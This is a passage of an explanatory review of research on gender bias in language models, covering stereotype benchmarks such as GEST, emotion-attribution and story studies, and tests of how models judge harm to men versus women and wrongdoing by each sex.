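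If the model gives the masculine form a probability of 0.06 and the feminine form 0.03, the ratio is 2. The team took the geometric mean of the ratios for each stereotype, so that ratios of 2 and 0.5 average to 1.

A ratio above 1 isn't evidence of a stereotype on its own, because a model may favour masculine forms whatever the sentence is about. It's more useful to compare the ratios for different stereotypes. If sentences about toughness have a higher ratio than sentences about beauty, a general preference for masculine forms can't explain the difference. The HONEST score doesn't include a comparison that would rule out such a preference.

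### Men as tough, but women not as weak

The table gives the average ratios in Slovak for three sizes of XLM-R, the multilingual model trained on web pages.

| Model | "Women are beautiful" | "Women are weak" | "Men are tough and rough" | "Men are leaders" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R base | 0.50 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| XLM-R large | 0.40 | 1.24 | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| XLM-R XL | 0.49 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 1.51 |

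All three models associated toughness with men much more than they did beauty. Only the largest model clearly separated toughness from weakness. The smallest gave sentences about weakness a slightly higher masculine ratio than sentences about toughness, though the difference could be due to chance.

Machine translation gave a similar result. When Google Translate translated the English sentences into Czech, it made the speaker a man in 95% of the sentences about weakness and 96% of those about toughness. In Polish the figures were 72% and 88%. In both languages, it made the speaker a man more often in sentences about weakness than in those about any of the other six stereotypes about women.

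The Slavic part of the test used only multilingual models, so it did not include SlovakBERT, Czert or PolBERT. One of them, mBERT, was trained only on Wikipedia and showed little stereotyping, or even the reverse. SlovakBERT, like XLM-R, was trained mostly on web pages, so it might well give similar results to XLM-R, but this is a guess.

Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, extended the test to 30 European languages and 24 generative models. They translated the sentences automatically and had professional translators check a sample from each language. The translators agreed with the gender labels 95.9% of the time. For each pair of sentences, the team calculated

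masculine share = 1 / (1 + e^(F − M)),

where M and F are the average log probabilities per token of the masculine and feminine versions. If M is −2.0 and F is −2.2, the masculine share is 0.55. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, which would give the feminine share, but this is almost certainly a slip.)

Toughness was again among the traits the models connected most strongly with men, along with strength, leadership and professionalism. "Women are weak" was one of only three stereotypes that were neutral or reversed in most languages, but in Slovenian the three models the team compared in most detail all connected weakness with women. In the Qwen 2.5 models, most stereotypes grew stronger as the models got larger, but the one about weak women did not.

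One possible reason that models connect strength with men but not weakness with women is that they react more to a sentence's topic than to its meaning. Pikuliak and colleagues found signs of this in 166 sentences that fit stereotypes about men but mention family or children. English masked models gave these sentences an average ratio of 0.98, close to the 1.00 for stereotypes about women and well below the 1.14 for stereotypes about men. The examples of weakness include being unable to lift something heavy and giving up on a strength sport. If models connect lifting and sport with men, that could offset any link between weakness and women.

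### Where GEST files an assault

In GEST, the sentences "I was assaulted last night and had to testify to the police" and "I could not defend myself" appear under "Women are weak", a stereotype whose definition includes the ideas that women are vulnerable and unable to defend themselves. Under "Men are tough and rough", by contrast, the speaker trades blows with an opponent, and under "Men are strong" the speaker warns people about a powerful punch.

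GEST classes fighting as stereotypically male and being attacked as stereotypically female, so it could score the same output in the opposite way to a word list. If a model made the victim of an assault a man, GEST would count the sentence as going against the stereotype, while the HONEST score would count it as a hurtful completion about a man if "assaulted" were in HurtLex.

The paper reports only the average for the whole category of 197 sentences, not which gender the models gave the person who was assaulted. But the team published the models' predictions, so another researcher could compare the sentences about attacks with the ones about heavy lifting. The topic problem would remain, since a model that connects violence with men might make the victim a man for that reason alone.

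"Tough and rough" is also much broader than "violent". Its examples include climbing a mountain without fear, ignoring safety rules and buying a pit bull. A model could associate all of these with men and still rarely complete "My son is a ___" with "murderer".

### Angry men and sad women

Anger is closer to violence than toughness is. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told five models to take on the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel in a given situation. The models, since replaced by newer ones, were GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The 7,586 situations came from a survey in which people from 37 countries described events from their own lives, such as a serious argument with someone dear to them.

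The team collected 227,580 answers using three wordings of the instruction and kept 212,936 after removing those longer than one word. The table shows how often the models gave four of the most common emotions.

| Emotion | In the role of a man | In the role of a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |

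The direction was the same in all five models, but the size of the gap varied. The largest Llama 2 model named anger about five times as often for men as for women (3,270 times versus 645). Mistral 7B had the smallest differences overall. When the models attributed anger to a man, they still attributed it to a woman in the same situation 53% of the time.

To check whether the gap reflected real experience, the team compared one model's answers with the emotions that people had reported in the survey. For this check, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to choose from seven emotions. In the role of a man, it gave anger for 93% of the events that had made people angry (its recall), but only 51% of its anger answers were correct (its precision). Dividing recall by precision gives the number of anger answers for each real report of anger:

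0.93 / 0.51 ≈ 1.8 for men, and 0.49 / 0.81 ≈ 0.6 for women.

The model therefore overstated men's anger and understated women's. By the same calculation, it attributed sadness to women about 2.1 times as often as women had reported it, and to men about as often as men had.

This is some of the best evidence that a model exaggerates a gender difference, but it has limits. The survey asked people to describe an event for each of the seven emotions, so it can't show how often men and women get angry in daily life. The instructions to the model also encouraged stereotypes. One version said it was critical to stay true to "the characteristics and attributes of this role". A model that has learned what people expect of men may use that knowledge only when told to act like a man.

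Anger also isn't the same as aggression, and the angry man is often the one who was wronged. When the prompt was "When I was insulted by a man", the Llama 2 model gave hurt as the emotion of an insulted woman and anger as that of an insulted man.

*AI Will Always Love You* (Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) examined more serious mistreatment. The researchers told five Llama models to play the user's husband, wife, boyfriend, girlfriend or partner, then described abusive or controlling things the user had done to that partner. When the largest Llama 3 model had to pick from nine emotions in the abusive situations, it chose anger more often when playing a man, and distress more often when playing a woman or a partner of unstated gender.

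But the overall results did not show that the models' emotions became significantly more stereotypical when they had a gendered role. When the Llama 3 model could name any emotion, anger was its most common answer both as a husband and with no role. As a boyfriend, it mostly answered with hurt. "Husband" and "boyfriend" both mean a man, so the difference must come from something more specific than a general picture of men.

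### What people and models associate with "masculine"

None of these tests measures whether people make the same associations as the models. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, gave people and models directly comparable scores. They used an existing survey in which people gave the first three words that came to mind for each of about 12,000 words. They also used a dataset of responses to the same words from three models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku, with the same number of repetitions.

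The researchers built a network for the people and one for each model, linking each word to the answers it had prompted. They gave one word, such as "masculine", a quantity called activation. At each step, a word kept half its activation and passed the rest to its neighbours, with more going along stronger links. The amount that finally reached a second word, such as "forceful", measured how closely the two were associated. In the paper's simplified example, "doctor" receives 0.3 from "man" and 0.2 from "woman", so it is more closely associated with men.

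The team started from five pairs of words, such as "father" and "mother", and measured how much activation reached 25 adjectives stereotypically used for men and 25 used for women. The adjectives for men include "aggressive", "hostile", "forceful" and "dominant".

People and all three models showed the expected associations, which were strongest in people and weakest in Mistral. This is good support for one part of the stereotype explanation, that people hold a set of associations about men that overlaps with aggression. It also suggests that these models had not exaggerated these associations.

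However, the overall score combines "hostile" with "logical", "athletic" and "intellectual", because the adjectives come from a study of gendered wording in job advertisements. A high score could therefore reflect ambition more than aggression. The starting word "masculine" was closely associated with many of the adjectives, but "father" was only weakly associated with them. This may be because "masculine" partly means having such traits, while "father" simply names a man. The Czech completion "murderer" followed "my son", which is more like "father" than "masculine".

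### Who commits the violence in stories by newer models

Stories can show who attacks whom, but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted perpetrators, victims and deaths by gender in model-written stories. The closest is *AI Bias Test*, an informal test by the technology news site eWeek, in which five models made women the victims and men the perpetrators or calm experts. The villains were polished, powerful men who threatened others through intellect, charm or status. This stereotype differs from that of the brutal man, and the test was too informal to show how often either appears.

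The academic studies measured other things:

- Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, analysed 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models. Stories for sons put more emphasis on agency (acting and achieving) and less on communion (warmth and relationships) than stories for daughters.
- Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated Stories*, based their prompts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the folklorist Vladimir Propp's character types, which include a villain. They read the stories closely, which suits questions about how a character is portrayed better than questions about how often men kill.
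- McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, submitted 112 story prompts to four chatbots. Men received plans and ambitions, while women received emotions and caring roles.

A German study is more directly comparable with the HONEST results because it adapted the same templates. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) had eight models complete sentences such as "[Name] is often described as" and write stories about named people, then looked for the words that depended most on gender. These included football for men, and art and fashion for women. The team mentions no comparable theme of violence, death or sickness for men, and toxicity was very low in all eight models. A rare word such as "murderer" could still have been more common for men without being picked out by this analysis.

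The team also asked the models to describe people with stereotypical traits, without stating a gender. Some of these traits concerned violence, but the published scores combine them with jobs, hobbies and all the other traits. For all eight models, the gender in the description matched the stereotype more than half the time (58% to 68%).

As with the Czech and Slovenian stories, any count of killers would need to allow for each model's overall mix of men and women. With no trait in the prompt, Claude 3 Haiku made 93% of its characters women, while Mistral's Nemo made 72% of them men. Grammatical gender also affected the mix. The German word for "person" is feminine and the word for "human being" is masculine, and GPT-4o mini gave the character the matching gender 80% of the time. In *Neutrality Bites* (2026), six models wrote 23,800 stories about animals, in which 9,673 of the animals were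 male and 513 female.

A program could do most of the counting. *Victim or Perpetrator?* (2020) used one to identify who does what to whom in film scripts, and found that female characters were more often the victims. The program was only moderately good at recognising violent lines, so researchers would still have to check a sample by hand.

### Men as aggressors and men as victims

The stereotype in these tests is that men attack and women suffer. It predicts that "murderer" should appear more often in completions about men, but "murdered" and "assaulted" more often in those about women. Homicide statistics fit the first prediction but contradict the second, since most homicide victims are men. Completions about victims are therefore the best place to tell the stereotype and the statistics apart. If a model writes "murdered" more often about men, the stereotype can't be the reason.

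The evidence that stereotypes explain completions about men as aggressors is fairly consistent but indirect. Models connect men with toughness and anger, and both people and models associate masculinity with a set of traits that includes aggression. Researchers would still need to show that these links lead to words such as "murderer" in ordinary completions.

The evidence about victims is mixed. The models in GEST and EuroGEST mostly did not connect weakness with women, but in the emotion tests, models attributed more sadness and fear to women than to men. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026), some models recognised abuse less often when the victim was a man with a female partner. None of these results is a reason to expect more male victims in completions.

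None of these tests covers death or sickness. The 16 stereotypes in GEST include nothing about men being sick or dying, although the team started with more than 100 candidates. Their absence is only weak evidence that people don't hold such beliefs, because the list doesn't include "violent" as a separate stereotype either.

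## How chat models judge violence against men and wrongdoing by men

A model might write more freely about harm to men because it treats that harm as less serious than harm to women. This bias could explain completions in which men are the victims, which a stereotype of violent men can't explain.

Several teams have tested whether models rate harm to men as more acceptable, and whether they judge men more harshly for the same misconduct. Most of the models they tested do at least one of these. But these judgments can't by themselves explain completions, because a model that condemns a killing can still write about one, and completing "My son is a ___" doesn't require a moral judgment. The tests also leave out illness and natural death.

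### GPT-4 and the nuclear apocalypse

Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4 dilemmas in which somebody must do harm to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-4 rated whether the harm was acceptable, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In the most detailed dilemma, a bomb disposal expert can get the code that disarms a bomb only by kidnapping and hurting an innocent person in a café. The expert was either Andrew or Amanda, and the victim was either Adam or Anna. They collected 20 answers for each combination.

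The average rating was 6.40 when Amanda hurt Adam and 1.75 when Andrew hurt Anna. The other two averages follow from the differences that the team reports:

| | Adam is the victim | Anna is the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew uses violence | 3.85 | 1.75 |
| Amanda uses violence | 6.40 | 3.10 |

The 4.65-point gap therefore combines two effects. Making the victim a man raised the rating by 2.1 or 3.3 points, depending on the attacker's gender, and making the attacker a woman raised it by 1.35 or 2.55 points, depending on the victim's. A stereotype of violent men might contribute to the second effect, since GPT-4 was less willing to approve of violence by a man, but it doesn't explain the first.

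Shorter questions gave a similar result. GPT-4 strongly disagreed all 50 times it was asked whether it is acceptable to harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Its average rating was 3.34 for harassing a man and 3.61 for sacrificing one person, so it rated harassing a woman as less acceptable than sacrificing somebody. The bias disappeared when the team asked GPT-4 to rank these acts by how wrong they are instead of judging them one at a time. It ranked the sacrifice as the most wrong in 18 of 20 rankings and made no distinction between male and female victims.

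### What the comparison of abuse and torture separates

Fulgu and Capraro suspected that OpenAI's training of GPT-4 had stressed violence against women. To test this, they compared GPT-4's responses about abuse with its responses about torture. If the responses reflected a general tendency to protect women from suffering, GPT-4 should object more to harming a woman than a man in both cases. If they instead reflected a learned reaction to a political issue, the gap should be much wider for abuse, because public debate about violence against women focuses more on abuse than on torture.

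GPT-4's answers fit the second prediction. Its average rating for abuse was 4.20 when the victim was a man and 1.00 when the victim was a woman. For torture the averages were 4.74 and 4.25, a difference that could be due to chance.

With only 20 answers per question, though, the test could easily have missed a modest gap for torture. The word "abuse" may also suggest different acts depending on the victim's sex, since "abuse a woman" probably suggests sexual or domestic abuse, while "abuse a man" could mean shouting at him. Torture is a more definite act and is familiar from stories about hidden bombs, whereas it's hard to imagine how abusing anyone would stop a nuclear war. Fulgu and Capraro acknowledge this last problem, which is why they wrote the café story.

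### Ten newer models

In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) put the questions about abuse and torture to ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026, asking each question 50 times. A higher number means the model rated the act as more acceptable.

| Model | Abuse, man / woman | Torture, man / woman |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
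| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 / 7.00 | 7.00 / 7.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.06 / 4.79 | 5.10 / 5.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.78 / 4.12 | 6.20 / 4.84 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.00 / 5.32 | 6.98 / 6.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.00 / 4.87 | 7.00 / 6.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.10 / 1.04 | 5.44 / 1.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.00 / 1.48 | 7.00 / 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 7.00 / 1.00 | 6.88 / 5.08 |

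Bolzoni and Capraro report that eight of the ten models showed a gender asymmetry in at least one of two studies. One study, unrelated to violence, had the models guess whether a boy or a girl had written a childish sentence such as "My favorit color is blue!", and DeepSeek showed an asymmetry only in that study. In the other study, which used the dilemmas, seven of the ten models showed a significant gap for abuse, torture or both, and all seven judged harm to men more acceptable than harm to women.

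The other three models gave the same answer every time. That isn't good evidence that they are unbiased, because this scale can't reveal a difference when a model always answers 1 or 7.

The average gap was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture, which supports the idea that models react especially to abuse of women. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits this idea almost perfectly, with the highest possible rating in three cases and 1.48 for abusing a woman. But GPT-5.5 also had a large gap for torture, which accounts for more than half of the torture total. Mistral Small 4 had a significant gap only for torture, the reverse of GPT-4's pattern. The cause of the asymmetry doesn't seem to work the same way in every model.

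### Six decision models and 120 comparisons

One fixed question about a nuclear apocalypse is a narrow basis for conclusions about models in general. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) varied both the wording and the disaster. It tested six decision models, which are language models built to choose among fixed options so that other software can act on the choice. The models rated how acceptable it is to insult, harass, abuse or torture a man or a woman to prevent one of five disasters, including a pandemic and the death of hostages.

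The average rating was higher when the victim was a man in all 120 comparisons, which covered every combination of six models, four acts and five disasters. This result is weaker than it sounds because the comparisons aren't independent, 30 of them concern insults rather than violence, and the smallest gap was only 0.03 points. When Havinga looked only at each model's top answer, the rating was higher for male victims in 85 comparisons and the same for both sexes in the other 35.

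When there was no disaster to prevent, the gaps for harassment, abuse and torture nearly disappeared (between −0.02 and 0.22 points). So these models don't appear to rate violence against men as acceptable in itself, but they rate it as more acceptable when it would prevent a disaster.

The café story gave a very different result with the decision models than with GPT-4. The ratings for Amanda hurting Adam and Andrew hurting Anna differed by 4.65 points with GPT-4, but by between 0.00 and 0.88 with the decision models. Havinga calculated ratings from the probabilities of the options, while Fulgu and Capraro collected written answers, but this probably doesn't explain the difference. Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that underlies one of the six decision models, had a gap of 0.42 by the first method and 0.40 by the second. GPT-4's ratings of 6.40 and 1.75 may well describe little more than that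 model as it was in 2024.

Havinga's results for torture also weaken the argument from abuse. Across the five disasters, five of the six models had a statistically clear gap for torture, and five had one for abuse.

### Harsher replies to men who admit misconduct

In other tests, the man is the one who did something wrong. For *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) built GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator describes their own bad behaviour, such as listening to a partner's private recordings without permission, and asks for an opinion. Each scenario has two versions, one opening with "I am a man" and the other with "I am a woman". About half of the benchmark covers conflict between partners, such as financial control, and the rest covers public disputes, such as taking credit for a colleague's work.

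The team collected replies from ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and had Gemini 3 Pro score them. These are the average differences:

| Measure | Conflicts between partners | Public disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Extra punitive words for men | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Extra sympathetic or mitigating words for women | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| How much more serious the reply made men's behaviour sound (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.40 | 0.04 |
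| How much more often the reply put all the blame on men | 23 points | 6 points |

All ten models used more punitive words for men in both kinds of conflict. In public disputes, however, their replies made the behaviour sound about equally serious for men and women, so the difference there was mostly in tone and blame.

Because Gemini 3 Pro was both a judge and one of the ten models, the team repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4, and 97.5% of the gaps had the same direction. Three people also compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the narrator's gender. Their majority view matched Gemini's scores 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the measure.

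There is only slight evidence here that a stereotype of violent men explains the harsher replies. If it did, the gap should be much wider when the misconduct is violent. The category for minor violence between partners did have the largest gaps in punitive words (4.2) and seriousness (0.49), but it also had the smallest gap in full blame, at 19 points. Its other gaps weren't far from those for invading a partner's privacy or controlling their money. It might also be fair to treat a shove by a man as more serious, because men are on average stronger than the women they push.

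The gaps tended to shrink as the misconduct became more serious, and nothing in the benchmark is nearly as serious as murder. The size of the gaps probably also depends on the scenarios. *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (the newsletter Popular AI, 2026) describes a November 2026 paper in which men in relationship conflicts received only 0.16 points more fault on a scale of 0 to 7.

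### Harshness towards men or protectiveness towards women

In GAMA-Bench's scenarios about partners, changing the narrator from a man to a woman also changes the partner from a woman to a man. A harsher reply to the man could therefore mean that the model is harder on men who do wrong or more protective of women who are wronged. The public disputes avoid this problem because they don't state the other person's gender. A smaller gap remains there, which suggests that the wrongdoer's gender matters to some extent.

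For *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. To separate the effect of the poster's gender from that of the other party's, they had GPT-4o rewrite each post in four versions, one for each combination of male and female. Four models then decided whether the poster was to blame.

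Making the poster a woman lowered her odds of being blamed by between 9% and 52%, depending on the model. Making the other party a woman multiplied the poster's odds of being blamed by between 2.7 and 9.2. The models were therefore more lenient towards women who might have done wrong, but the other party's gender made a much bigger difference.

Odds can make an effect look larger than it is. They are the probability of blame divided by the probability of no blame:

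odds = p / (1 − p).

If a model has a 5% chance of blaming the poster when the other party is a man, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 9.2 gives 0.48, a probability of about 33%. A starting chance of 0.1% would rise to only 0.9%. Most of the posts had a fairly clear answer, so changing a person's gender altered only 5% to 19% of verdicts. Between 64% and 73% of those changes favoured women.

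Swapping genders also turns some couples into same-sex couples, which could affect the verdict, so the team repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were not about romance. In all four models, the odds of blame were still roughly two to four times as high when the other party was female.

When the other party was a woman, the models rated her as more vulnerable and more harmed, but also as more reasonable and less responsible for the quarrel. Higher ratings for harm, sympathy and reasonableness predicted a changed verdict more consistently than higher ratings for vulnerability did. The models seem to side with the woman partly because they judge her to be in the right, so "protectiveness" may not quite describe this pattern.

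The design has no gender-neutral version, so it can't show whether models judge men more harshly or women more leniently. Popular AI reports that in a 2024 study by Levy and colleagues, models favoured women most in romantic conflicts, then people with gender-neutral names, then men. That order suggests that models do both to some extent.

The balance is different when the question is about violence itself. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* asked models whether each of 475 Reddit posts about troubled relationships, again in all four gender combinations, described partner violence. The table shows how often two of the models answered yes.

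| Who mistreats whom | Grok 3 | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| A man mistreats a man | 19.9% | 17.1% |
| A man mistreats a woman | 19.7% | 16.2% |
| A woman mistreats a woman | 16.1% | 14.8% |
| A woman mistreats a man | 16.4% | 12.2% |

In Grok 3, the victim's gender made almost no difference, while a male perpetrator made the label more likely. OpenAI's model showed much the same pattern and applied the label least often when a woman mistreated a man. One would expect this pattern from a model that connects men with violence, whether it learned the connection from a stereotype or from real differences in who commits serious violence. Protectiveness towards women would instead make the victim's gender matter most.

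The results for the other two models are less clear. Llama 4 used the label more often for same-sex couples. For Gemini 3, the paper prints identical figures for male and female couples on all ten of its measures, which is probably a mistake. No experts labelled the posts, so none of the models' answers can be checked against a correct one.

### Training or text as the cause

Fulgu and Capraro attribute GPT-4's answers to its training on human feedback and argue that efforts to make the model sensitive to violence against women went too far. Besides the comparison of abuse with torture, they cite two differences between GPT-4 and people. In one survey, only 13% of people considered rape worse than homicide, whereas GPT-4 rated even harassing a woman as less acceptable than sacrificing a person. In an earlier experiment, the decision-maker's gender did not affect how people judged similar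 dilemmas.

Some later findings are consistent with this. Bolzoni and Capraro cite a 2026 study by Lam and Mesch in which several models recommended lighter sentences for women in cases of partner violence, but not for other offences. In Bolzoni and Capraro's own dilemmas, models refused to answer only when the victim was female, mostly in cases of abuse. This matches GPT-5's more frequent refusals of prompts about women.

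The rival explanation is that models learn the asymmetry from ordinary text, before anyone trains them to chat. People show a similar asymmetry. Bolzoni and Capraro describe experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman, a tendency psychologists call moral chivalry. Writers with this tendency could pass it on to a model even if they don't believe that men are violent.

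There is less evidence that the stereotype of violent men in particular is responsible. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* attributes its results to bias in online text but doesn't test this. *Real Men are Tough* (2026) reports that models attribute behaviour that fits traditional norms of masculinity to men even when a story gives no evidence for it, and models also attribute more anger to men. Either tendency could make a man seem guiltier, but nobody has shown that it changes a verdict. *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales) examined how people judge one another online and found no gender bias, which suggests that online text may not be the source.

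The most direct way to compare the two explanations is to test a model before and after chat training, as Si and colleagues did with a small model, Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often its replies put all the blame on the narrator.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Partners, men / women | Public disputes, men / women |
|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 19.3% / 11.8% | 50.6% / 40.7% |
| After chat training (July 2025 version) | 48.9% / 23.3% | 65.3% / 52.4% |

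The model already blamed men more before chat training, so that training can't be the only cause. After chat training, the gap in conflicts between partners grew from 7.5 to 25.6 points. This was partly because the model blamed everyone more often, but the ratio of men's rate to women's also rose, from 1.6 to 2.1. In public disputes the ratio hardly moved (from 1.24 to 1.25). Chat training evidently strengthened the asymmetry between partners, which fits an emphasis on how men treat women, but these results don't show what in the training was responsible. The punitive words are harder to interpret because, before chat training, the model used more of them for women in conflicts between partners and more for men in public disputes.

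Havinga's results suggest that such growth needn't come from training about violence against women. He compared Kev, one of the six decision models, with Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the model its developer started from, which had no chat training. Kev's additional training was meant to teach it to choose between options. Even so, when the disaster was a nuclear apocalypse, the gap roughly doubled, from 0.46 points in the original model to 0.93 in Kev for harassment, and from 0.34 to 0.74 for torture. The comparison is rough because Havinga had to read the two models' answers in different ways, and the original model often changed its answer when the options changed order.

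Five of the six models Havinga tested were slightly more likely to give a woman than a man a favourable answer in decisions that involved no violence, such as those about loans, visas and transplants. The average probability of a favourable answer differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Training that stresses violence against women would also not obviously explain this difference. AI companies rarely publish the examples and ratings they use in chat training, so outside researchers can't check how much of this material concerned violence against women.
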